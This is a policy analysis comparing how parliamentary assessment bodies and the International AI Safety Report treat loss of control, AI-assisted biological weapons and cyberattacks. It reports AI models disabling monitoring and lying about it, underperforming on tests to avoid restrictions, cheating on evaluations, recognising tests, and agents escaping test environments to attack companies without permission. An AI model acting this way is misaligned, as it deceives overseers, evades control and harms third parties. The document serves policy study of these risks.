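RAND Europe and its co-authors ask the president of the European Commission to commission an "AGI Preparedness Report" modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. A politician with great authority would lead it, finish it within months and present it to the heads of government. It would cover which AI capabilities Europe can safely buy from others, how societies could cope with employment shocks, and how countries could govern AGI together.

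They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and they think it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. Such a report would be a plan for the executive, and its title implies that AGI is worth preparing for, an assumption that a parliament would still need someone to test. STOA could do so, since its "scientific foresight" category exists for uncertain trends.

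In the Lords, Baroness Harding suggested a commission on superintelligence like the Warnock committee of the 1980s, which proposed a 14-day limit for experiments on human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only two days. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, supported her. Lord Clement-Jones pointed out that a Lords committee had recommended the Warnock approach eight years earlier and nobody had followed it. When Lord Tarassenko asked in February for an expert working group, Lord Leong pointed to the institute's tests of more than 30 models. Those tests measure what current models can do, which is necessary for an answer, but Lord Tarassenko had asked where the rate of progress was leading.

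### Old statements against the evidence of late 2026

Existing AI is powerful but uneven. According to RAND Europe's paper, general-purpose systems win gold medals at international mathematics olympiads and beat top programmers in competitions, but cannot reliably fold laundry. The AI Security Institute wrote in a letter that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. The institute thought, with much uncertainty, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The prime minister read the letter to MPs on 30 November, according to Byrne (2026) in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

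| Statement | Source | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI with broad reasoning abilities is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future | GAO article, 2019 | Now wrong |
| Today's AI presents no risk of running out of control | STOA, 2020 | Now wrong, if repeated about today's AI |
| Progress seems to be slowing | An OPECST rapporteur, 2024 | Now wrong |
| General AI is unlikely for decades | GAO, 2018 | Still open |
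| An AI catastrophe in the UK is not likely within three years | Lords committee, 2024 | Open until February 2027 |
| Existential risks will almost certainly not manifest within three years | Lords committee, 2024 | Open until February 2027 |
| It is highly likely that they will not manifest within a decade | Lords committee, 2024 | Open until February 2034 |
| AGI is not possible with current technology | STOA, 2020 | Too vague to check |
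| Superintelligence is not a risk in the short to medium term | OPECST, 2023 | Too vague to check |

The Foundation for American Innovation paraphrased the 2019 statement from a GAO article. "Foreseeable" doesn't specify a number of years, but it should cover at least four to be useful, and within four years a single system could reason about mathematics, law and software.

Alexandre Sabatou's remark to OPECST in November 2024, which he qualified when he made it, held up for even less time. Fifteen months later, Lord Tarassenko told the House of Lords that, according to the second International AI Safety Report, AI capabilities were improving faster than anticipated.

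Boucher's assurance about control was about the AI of 2020 and may well have been right then, but the escape in July 2026 makes it unsafe to repeat. The escape was not a full loss of control, because people contained the agent, but they took days to notice that it was missing. GAO's September 2025 statement that agents were limited to specific purposes may still be true, but it is less reassuring now that an agent has broken into another company. In January 2026 the House of Lords Library reported that experts agreed current systems could not undermine human control, and the escape six months later gave reason to revisit that statement.

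GAO's 2018 forecast is harder to judge. GAO reported only that "some observers" thought general AI unlikely for decades, which would be true if just two people thought so. Barbara Comstock made a real prediction in the June 2018 hearing when she said AGI was decades away. "Decades" means at least 20 years, so AGI arriving before 2038 would refute her prediction, and most of RAND Europe's range of 2030 to 2040 falls before then. Whether the forecast holds also depends on the definition. GAO's general AI had to match people in every kind of situation, including physical chores such as laundry. A system could do most paid office work by 2032 and still not qualify, so GAO's observers would be right even though Congress would be unprepared for that system.

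The same problem makes it impossible to judge whether Boucher's 2020 statement was right, because he used two definitions of AGI. The looser one requires only breadth, and the general-purpose models of 2026 meet it. Since those models descend from the Transformer of 2017, the statement would be wrong by that definition. The stricter one also requires the ability of a typical human, and by that definition the statement may still be right. He also did not explain whether "current technology" meant the basic method, the computers of the day or both. One of his reasons, that AI needed far more information than a person to learn, did not hold up for long. A month before he wrote it, OpenAI had published its GPT-3 paper, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", which reported that the model could pick up a new task from a handful of examples.

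The Lords committee gave dates for its forecasts, so people can check them. The first two run out in February 2027. By early December 2026 no AI-caused event had killed thousands of people in the UK, so the committee looks likely to be right. But three quiet years would be weak evidence that it forecast better or worse than a sceptic who thought catastrophe much less likely, because both expected them. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35%. Suppose the peers meant 30%, and a sceptic put the chance of catastrophe at 1%. Three quiet years then had a 70% chance by the peers' forecast and a 99% chance by the sceptic's. After three such years, someone who trusted both equally in 2024 should give the sceptic a weight of 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.70), or about 59%.

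The forecast about existential risks is also hard to check because "manifest" could mean two things. If it means extinction, nobody could ever find the forecast wrong, because nobody would be left to record the error. If it means the appearance of a system that could cause extinction, the institute's letter is already relevant, and the seven years that remain are a long time at the current pace of AI development.

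OPECST's 2023 statement cannot be proved wrong, because OPECST did not say how long the "medium term" is. Five years would end in 2028 and fifteen in 2038. A year later, OPECST's rapporteurs used the same phrase for when AGI might become possible, again without a date.

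## The evidence in the International AI Safety Report and frontier-risk research

The International AI Safety Report comes out in successive editions, whereas an assessment body usually publishes one study of AI and does not go back to correct its forecasts. Governments asked for the report at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and an interim version and two full editions have appeared since.

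### Who writes it and who can object

More than 30 people wrote the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with Yoshua Bengio as chair (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Specialists outside the team commented on early drafts. A fuller draft then went to an Expert Advisory Panel, senior researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, companies, and civil-society groups. The writers took up comments where they thought it appropriate, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the report.

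Governments take part through the panel, to which 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated a member. The panel gave only technical feedback, so governments could object to findings but not remove them. China nominated a member, but the United States did not, although nearly two-thirds of the notable AI models of 2024 came from there. However, the American companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the draft.

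The 2026 edition has no section for dissenting opinions, which members of a German Enquete Commission can attach to their commission's report. It records disagreement in the main text, with references for each view. On loss of control, it cites six works for the view that human extinction is a plausible outcome and four for the view that such catastrophes are implausible. The number of references does not show how many researchers hold each view.

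Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that it faced "an unprecedented threat" from AI that its makers could not control (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). The report has a disclaimer that separates it from its chair's views, and its contributors include well-known sceptics. Two of them, senior adviser Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, one of the report's writers, wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*.

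The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. For each risk, it describes the measures tried or proposed, their limits, and the choices policymakers face.

### From the interim version to the 2026 edition

The interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out in May 2024, a few days before a summit in Seoul. OPECST's rapporteurs summarised this version. The first full edition followed in January 2025, and two short updates came out late that year. The second full edition, from February 2026, is still the latest. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems.

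The International AI Safety Report also described what had changed in the year between its full editions. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes. Twelve companies had published or updated documents on how they would manage the risks of more capable models. Testing had become harder because models more often detected that they were being tested.

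The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report covers evidence published before December 2025, so some of it is now a year old. The UN also has a scientific panel on AI, co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Its preliminary report, from 1 July 2026, has a wider scope that includes human rights, culture and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

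### What the 2026 edition covers

The International AI Safety Report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Such systems already exist, so its analysis does not depend on whether AGI is coming. The report describes three plausible paths for progress up to 2030: it could slow, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

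They sort the risks into three categories:

- Malicious use covers crime with AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control.
- Systemic risks cover effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions.

### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". A chatbot that threatens its users does not meet this definition. They describe it as an example of misalignment, a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society.

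The International AI Safety Report argues that loss of control can happen only if AI systems have the necessary abilities, tend to use them against human control, and are deployed where they can do damage.

To escape human control, an AI system would need abilities that include planning over long periods, deceiving people, evading oversight, and making copies of itself that keep running elsewhere. In laboratory experiments, models have disabled simulated monitoring and made false statements about it afterwards. Some have done worse on tests when researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions. Late in 2025, though, agents still lost track of long tasks and could not reliably get past identity checks to rent computers. The length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

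A system might use such abilities against people because somebody told it to, or because it was misaligned. The writers explain two ways that misalignment can arise in training:

- Developers may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.
- A system may learn the wrong lesson from the right reward. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

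The third condition depends on what people connect a system to and what they permit it to do. An agent that can rent computers has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks. Of the three conditions, legislators can influence this one most directly, for example by restricting the use of AI in power grids or banking. The International AI Safety Report notes that such restrictions would also reduce the benefits of AI, and that competition pushes companies to loosen their own limits.

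The International AI Safety Report gives no probability for loss of control. According to the report, current systems did not pose an immediate risk of it, and there was too little evidence to determine whether the behaviour seen in laboratories would lead to it. The report traces the disagreement among experts to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will behave and where people will deploy it. These match the three conditions for loss of control, so a legislator can ask a sceptical witness which condition they expect not to be met.

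### Biological and chemical weapons

The concern is that AI could supply expertise to people who want to cause mass harm but lack the knowledge to do it. The evidence that AI models have such knowledge is strong. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to new models in 2025 as a precaution.

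The International AI Safety Report is much less certain about AI's effect on real danger. Someone who wants a weapon still has to obtain equipment and controlled materials and do difficult work by hand, and some experts think these barriers remain high for novices. Experts also disagree about whether AI mainly makes skilled people faster or gives unskilled people a chance of success they did not have before.

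Specialised AI tools for biology may be harder to control than chatbots. One study of the best-performing tools judged that 23% had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Anyone could therefore obtain about one in seven of the best tools despite their high potential for misuse. Another study found that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards. But the same tools help scientists design medicines, so a general restriction would hinder that work.

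### Cyberattacks

The International AI Safety Report had more real-world evidence for cyber misuse than for any other risk it covered. According to the report, criminals and groups with links to governments were already using AI to find weaknesses in software, write malicious code and adapt it to particular targets. The report did not establish whether AI had increased the number or severity of attacks, or whether it would help attackers more than defenders, since both can use a system that finds flaws quickly.

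The executive summary of the International AI Safety Report says that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software" in a competition. According to the fuller account, the organisers had planted these flaws. Planted flaws make the results easier to score, because the organisers know how many there are, but the results are weaker evidence of what an attacker could find in a bank's systems.

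The International AI Safety Report found no case, as of late 2025, of an AI system carrying out a real attack by itself from start to finish. It described agents as too unreliable over long sequences of steps to do so. Both statements were out of date within months.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues wrote the Safety Report to help with what they call the "evidence dilemma", which arises because AI changes faster than researchers can gather evidence about its effects. Legislators who act early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

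Early action can go wrong, as it has with rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since improved their models by giving them more computing power when they answer, which these thresholds do not count. Waiting is risky with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Developers cannot recall these models, so a legislature that waited for proof of danger would be too late to withdraw one.

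Evidence about AI capabilities can become outdated before a law based on it passes. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete on their own had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it grows almost sixfold in a year. If a law took two years to pass, models could by then handle tasks about 34 times as long as those its drafters had in mind. The next two models that AISI reported on were well ahead of the trend.

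The UN panel restated the dilemma in July 2026. Xinhua reported the panel's warning that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. This version leaves out the possible harm from acting too early, which legislators also have to consider.

The dilemma is less severe for measures that produce evidence. A duty to report incidents, for example, costs relatively little, is easy to repeal and gives the next legislature new information. According to the Safety Report, China, the EU and the United States have all begun to introduce such measures.

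Some developers use "if-then" commitments, in which they decide beforehand what they will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. This approach was tested in 2025, when Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The company's tests had not established that the model had reached its threshold for weapons risk, but it could not rule this out. Most such commitments are voluntary, and they depend on tests that can detect the danger.

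### Capability evaluations and the Zero Energy test

AISI tests models' skill at cyberattacks on ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, according to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

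AISI then built something harder. Its staff spent five months on a range called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The network followed many recommended security practices and had no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had broken in without human help. Constantin gives the figures:

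| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." A parliament should not expect much warning if the people who design the tests cannot predict when a model will pass them.

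GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of how well it performs against this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 only about 5% of the time, so its real rate against this network is probably higher. The runs do not show how it would do against a different network.

The test was also easier than a real attack. No security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer should not be able to repeat the result. But testing without safeguards is the right way to estimate what a thief could do with a stolen copy of a model.

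AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk. Under OpenAI's published definition, a model is Critical if, without much human direction, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets. Zero Energy bears mainly on the second ability, since it was one simulated network.

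Other tests leave models more room to improve. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group. Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, which suggests that the labels reflect what people find difficult.

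A model may also score well by cheating, which can make it look more capable than it is. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model's willingness to cheat is still evidence about how it behaves. Scores also rise when testers give a model more computing power, so a low score may only mean that the testers stopped too soon.

In another AISI experiment, an AI agent in an isolated environment worked out which organisation was running it and identified one of its staff, despite countermeasures. Such knowledge weakens tests of loss of control most, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test.

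### Trials with novices

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, but not whether a novice could understand its advice and act on it. Researchers study this with uplift trials, in which some people work with an AI model and others have only the internet. Because a trial with real weapons would be illegal and dangerous, participants do harmless tasks that resemble parts of making a weapon, or only write plans.

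Bengio and colleagues reported that early trials found AI had little or no effect, but that a newer Anthropic trial found it helped substantially. In that trial, published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, participants wrote plans for how someone might acquire a biological weapon, and graders scored the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%, and people with a version of the model without safeguards averaged 63% (both ±13 percentage points).

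The research organisation Active Site published a larger trial in February 2026, in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that stood in for steps in producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the main series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but chance could explain the differences.

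The models of 2025 may have helped people much more with planning than with hands-on work, which would support the experts who stress the practical barriers. But with only nine successes among 153 people, the Active Site trial could have missed a moderate effect. It also tested models from mid-2025, which developers had replaced by the time the results came out.

### Observed incidents

Incidents are evidence of what AI does outside planned experiments. In late 2025, one developer reported that attackers had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. Outsiders could not check this estimate.

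Attack counts alone do not show what caused the attacks. The Safety Report cites an 87% rise in one year in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. It says AI probably contributed little to that rise, and notes that better detection can also raise the count.

In 2026, AI agents caused incidents without any criminal directing them. Besides the OpenAI escape in July, Anthropic agents reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and broke into companies, according to *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The OpenAI agents communicated and worked together before the attack on Hugging Face.

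During one of AISI's own routine cyber evaluations, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI disclosed the incident, tightened the security of its tests and published an inquiry into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved that way. In separate simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attempted similar attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

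These incidents make it hard to argue that agents act against instructions only in contrived experiments. They do not show how often it happens, because nobody outside the companies knows how many agents ran without trouble, and nobody can count the escapes that went unnoticed. Several of the incidents also began in tests where agents had instructions to attack something, which is not how most customers use AI.

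### Evidence that comes through developers

Most of this evidence depends on AI companies. They supplied the model versions without safeguards that AISI and others tested, and they decide which incidents to disclose. The Safety Report's chart comparing AI with experts on knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons uses OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as its sources. The report marks references from AI companies with an asterisk, so readers can at least see how much it relies on them.

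Outsiders can seldom repeat frontier-risk research because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. Companies also have internal models more capable than those they sell, so the public evidence may describe older systems.

Independent researchers can examine open-weight models more fully than closed ones. In 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, anyone could download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027. AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the most recent jumps in ability.

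### Surveys of experts

Surveys are the usual source of probability estimates for events that have never happened. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The survey was much larger than their 2017 one, which Peter Bentley had mocked in his essay for the European Parliament. The median respondent gave about a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance.

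Only about 15% of the invited researchers replied to the survey. If 45% of those who replied gave extinction at least a 10% chance, the true share among everyone invited could range from about 7%, if all the nonrespondents thought the risk was smaller, to about 92%, if they all thought it was at least that large. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone cannot rule out anything in between.

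Wording affected the forecasts of AI progress even more. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. The date for all tasks had been 2060 in the same group's survey a year earlier. A forecast that moves 13 years in one year is a poor basis for a law that depends on a particular date.

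## The same risks compared across the two literatures

Loss of control and AI-assisted biological weapons have to be assessed differently. Loss of control in the full sense has never happened, while states made biological weapons long before AI existed, so for that risk the question is what AI adds. Five documents allow a comparison. Legislators wrote or received four of them: Boucher's 2020 study for STOA, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the 2024 report that Sabatou and colleagues wrote for OPECST, and GAO's April 2025 report on the effects of generative AI. The fifth is the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues.

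Part of the difference is timing. Boucher finished in June 2020, while Bengio and colleagues could use evidence from late 2025. Timing explains less for OPECST and GAO. The interim Safety Report came out six months before OPECST's vote, and 75 experts had contributed to it, according to the UK government's *Rapport scientifique international sur la sécurité de l’IA avancée*. The first full edition came out in January 2025, three months before GAO published. It reported that "evidence of additional risks is gradually emerging" (quoted in Carrier Management, 2025).

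### Loss of control

| Document | Meaning given | Evidence cited | Time horizon | Likelihood | Action offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOA, 2020 | AI takes over its own development and escapes human control | Häggström's essay; technical obstacles to AGI; one expert survey | None, but AGI speculative "for many years to come" | "Today's AI presents no such risks" | Slower development, joint research, walled-off systems |
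| Lords committee, 2024 | A highly capable machine pursues its own objectives, which may be hidden from people or bad for them | Witnesses and written submissions | Three years and ten years | Existential risk "almost certain" not to manifest in three years, "highly likely" not to in ten | Monitoring, warning signs, mandatory tests |
| OPECST, 2024 | None for loss of control; existential risk means the destruction of life on Earth or a drastic, irreversible loss of its potential | Hearings, trends in computing power, press reports | AGI possible in the medium or long term | Existential risk less likely than AGI | Less attention to existential risk at summits |
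| GAO, 2025 | None; the example is an AI system that threatens its users | That example | None | Might emerge | None aimed at this risk |
| Safety Report, 2026 | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | Laboratory experiments, capability evaluations, trends | Paths for AI progress up to 2030 | No immediate risk from the systems of late 2025; no probability | Measures and their limits, without recommendations |

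The same event could count as loss of control under some of these definitions and not others. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent left its secure test area and attacked another company before people contained it. The agent did not take over its own development, so it was not runaway AI in Boucher's sense. The incident does not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition either, because people regained control. Under the Lords committee's wording, it depends on whether the agent was pursuing objectives of its own or carrying out its instructions in a way nobody wanted. The attack would easily qualify by the standard of GAO's example, in which threats from a chatbot are enough. A legislator who learned that one body thought loss of control very unlikely and another thought it might emerge could not tell whether they disagreed about AI or only about the term.

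Three of the five documents also treat one form of loss of control as a real problem, but under other names. The House of Lords Library later called it passive loss of control. The Lords committee listed "gradual over-reliance", in which people hand more and more important decisions to machines, as a separate danger from loss of control. Boucher counted such over-reliance among the problems of existing AI, citing experiments in which people reversed their own correct decisions to match a system's wrong advice. Bengio and colleagues classed damage to people's ability to make decisions as a systemic risk.

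Boucher also noted that making AI more reliable would not prevent people from losing their autonomy. If they knew that a machine made better decisions than they did, they might come to rely on it for everything, even though no one had made a mistake.

### Biological weapons

Apart from a footnote in OPECST's report, Boucher, the French rapporteurs and GAO left this subject out, which leaves two documents to compare.

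| | Lords committee, 2024 | Safety Report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning given | One possible cause of a catastrophe with more than 1,000 deaths in the UK | AI gives expertise to people who want to cause mass harm but lack the knowledge |
| Evidence cited | Witnesses and written submissions | Tests of models' knowledge, trials with novices, studies of biological AI tools |
| Time horizon | Three years | Existing models |
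| Likelihood | "Not likely", but the committee could not rule it out | Uncertain; some developers could not rule out that their models would help |
| Action offered | Mandatory tests, warning signs, powers to order a recall | Safeguards and their cost to legitimate research, without recommendations |

The Lords committee took its threshold from the British government's National Risk Register, which ranks dangers by their effects on five levels, from minor (up to 8 deaths) to catastrophic (more than 1,000). The committee expected the most immediate security risks from language models to be minor to moderate (no more than 200 deaths), because models would at first make existing crimes easier.

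The register let the committee rate an AI-assisted attack on the same scale as dangers the government already plans for, without a theory of machine minds. But it ranks events by size and does not separate AI's contribution from everything else that made an attack possible. Bengio and colleagues focused on that contribution, meaning how much more someone can do with a model than without one, and they did not estimate how many people might die.

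A legislator needs to know both how many people an attack could kill and how much AI raises its probability. As a hypothetical example, suppose the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 10,000 people is 1% without AI and 1.5% with it. AI then adds 0.005 × 10,000 = 50 expected deaths a year. The register offers a way to think about the number of deaths, and trials with novices provide some evidence about the increase in probability. None of the five documents combines the two.

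### Where the writers agree

None of the writers thought that the AI of their own time could permanently escape human control. All five documents describe people already misusing AI, or the means of misusing it. None gives a percentage for either risk, although the Lords committee's phrases come close to one, and none recommends halting AI development.

Most of the writers also complained about missing information, and the Lords committee called the lack of agreed warning signs an "intelligence blind spot". Even Boucher, who called AGI speculative, wrote that people should examine many possible paths for AI while there was time to shape them.

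The two literatures disagree mainly about what to do with a future danger that nobody can yet measure. Their answers largely followed from the categories they had already chosen, as one finding shows. In a laboratory experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, a model disabled its simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it. Boucher sorted risks by the readiness of the technology, so he would have had trouble placing this one, because the model exists but the runaway AI it brings to mind does not. The Lords committee sorted risks by deaths and dates. Since nobody died, the finding could matter only as a warning sign, and the committee had no list of those. GAO sorted risks by their effects on people, so it would have classed the false statements as inaccurate output, like any other wrong answer.

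OPECST's rapporteurs considered a finding of this kind, in which a model wrote that someone seemed to be testing it. Because they sorted opinions into pessimistic and optimistic, they treated it as evidence on whether machines can reflect. Bengio and colleagues had a category for such findings, a system's tendency to use its abilities against human control, which is one of their three conditions for losing control. A new experiment can therefore change their assessment, whereas the same experiment would have changed little in the other four documents.

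### Testing the possible causes

GAO wrote that it "was asked to conduct a technology assessment of generative AI effects, particularly its risks", and the senators' request letter had mentioned human extinction. GAO turned the request into three questions, on environmental effects, human effects and policy options. The request therefore does not explain why GAO wrote only one sentence on loss of control.

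The question each review set out to answer explains more in the other cases. Governments at Bletchley asked for a review of the safety of advanced AI and received one. The Lords committee set out to examine the next three years, which is why its main forecasts stop there. In one hearing, according to the UK Parliament's transcript, the committee's chair asked Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of the AI company Cohere, where language models belonged in the debate between "limited" and "existential" risk. Biological weapons fit neither description. The committee's report went beyond those two categories and included a separate section on catastrophic risk between its sections on near-term and existential risk.

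**The need for cross-party trust.** This need explains why GAO and the Safety Report stop short of recommendations, but not why GAO left out evidence, since a legislator of any party can read a test result. Nor did writers with less need for trust say more about the risks. Boucher had nobody to please, as his study's disclaimer made him solely responsible for its content, yet he offered no estimate. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the most detail, although they had to keep the confidence of some 30 governments, including China's, which could comment on the text but not veto it.

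OPECST's rapporteurs openly preferred to focus on observed harm, contrasting existential risk with the "real and certain" risks of existing systems. GAO, however, repeated an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres would grow from about 4% of US electricity demand in 2022 to 6% in 2026, in the same report as its sentence on loss of control. GAO was willing to report harm that had not happened yet if somebody was already measuring the quantity and an official body had projected it. In April 2025 there was no official forecast for loss of control, but government institutes had begun to measure some of the relevant abilities, and GAO could have reported those measurements as it reported electricity use.

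**Reliance on published sources.** This cause fits Boucher best. He had little to review in 2020, because studies of whether chatbots could help someone make a biological weapon began to appear in 2023. Even later, academic journals alone would have given a reviewer a strange picture of loss of control. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched Scopus and Web of Science in September 2024 for work on AI and existential or catastrophic risk. They found 233 entries and kept 81 papers after removing duplicates and papers that were not mainly about the subject. Many of the 81 assumed that machines would become conscious, left AGI undefined, or calculated the odds of disaster from very little evidence. Almost none discussed the chips, money and politics that AI depends on.

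Much of the experimental work that Bengio and colleagues used comes from companies, government institutes and researchers who publish outside journals. A reviewer with strict standards for sources could therefore collect the weakest arguments for the danger and miss the best evidence. Such standards can't explain GAO's treatment of the risk, because GAO was already reading company papers.

**Staff expertise.** The Lords committee had a clerk, a policy analyst, an operations officer and a specialist adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. It produced dated forecasts and asked for warning signs. GAO's technology team was many times larger but produced only one sentence on these risks, so the number of experts does not explain what a body leaves out. Expertise does help to prevent errors, such as the OPECST rapporteurs' misreading of GPT-4's score on the MATH test.

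GAO spent 17 months on its report and OPECST spent 16 on its own, so neither could include the latest models. But developers and governments were already discussing AI-assisted biological weapons in 2023, before either body had finished its research. A later hearing can also correct a report, though it cannot replace one. In its 2025–26 session, OPECST held a new morning meeting on AI, led by two of the three rapporteurs of its 380-page report. According to the minutes published by the Assemblée nationale, the meeting was held because some developments were arriving "faster than we imagined" (in translation) and members needed to understand the new reasoning models.

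Scope seems to be the most important cause. Under GAO's design handbook, staff settle a study's scope at the start, and GAO's standards would rule out an objective such as "estimate the chance that AI escapes control" because nobody has the evidence. But GAO could have asked what abilities a system would need to escape control and which of them current models had shown. GAO's definition of technology assessment would have allowed that question, and published tests would have provided much of the evidence needed to answer it.

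### The case for setting speculative risks aside

Some critics think legislatures were right to keep their distance. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published O'Shaughnessy's *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023) a few weeks before the Bletchley summit. The article asked policymakers to consider whether concern about superintelligence was taking resources from known problems, justifying expensive policies, and keeping people out of the debate.

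The companies' voluntary commitments to the White House applied only to models more powerful than those already on sale, so they did little about the reliability of existing products. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed to Congress a licensing scheme that was "not for what these models are capable of today", and he avoided hard questions about privacy and copyright. Licences for training advanced AI would burden small firms and open-source developers. Once leaders treat AI as a security matter, they discuss it in bodies such as the G7, where civil rights groups have no seat.

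In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) objected to the reasoning behind the concern, which they linked to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions in the present. They argued that, on this view, even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any present harm once it is multiplied by a practically infinite number of future people. The probability comes from polling experts about something that has never happened, so the calculation looks more exact than it is. It also has no natural place for a person's right not to suffer discrimination.

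Loi and colleagues also thought superintelligence was a convenient topic for companies. If it stays under control, profits are safe, and if it does not, profits no longer matter, so a company can worry about it in public at no cost. They added that this reasoning leaves out slower routes to disaster, since human rights violations can weaken democracy, and weakened democracies may be unable to cooperate against any existential threat.

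Bareis and two colleagues made the academic version of the argument. All three are affiliated with the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, which runs TAB for the Bundestag, so the paper comes from within the field of technology assessment. Forecasting needs a trend and scenario planning needs a manageable number of possible futures, and in their view loss of control offers neither. That leaves "vision assessment", in which researchers study an imagined future for its hidden assumptions and its influence on the present. Using this method, they concluded that existential risk from AI was closer to a "wishful worry" than to a plausible path that policymakers should treat as a priority. "Wishful worry" is the historian David Brock's term for a problem that would be nice to have compared with the real ones.

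They also borrowed the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's warning about "if and then" reasoning. A discussion begins with the claim that if AGI arrives and its goals conflict with ours, then people could lose control. By the end, the listener has forgotten both conditions and is planning for loss of control as if it were certain.

### The case for assessing them early

Defenders of early assessment reply that governments have foresight offices because some harms are severe and uncertain. O'Shaughnessy partly conceded this by comparing superintelligence with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which defence ministries plan for even though nobody can prove or disprove in advance that it will happen.

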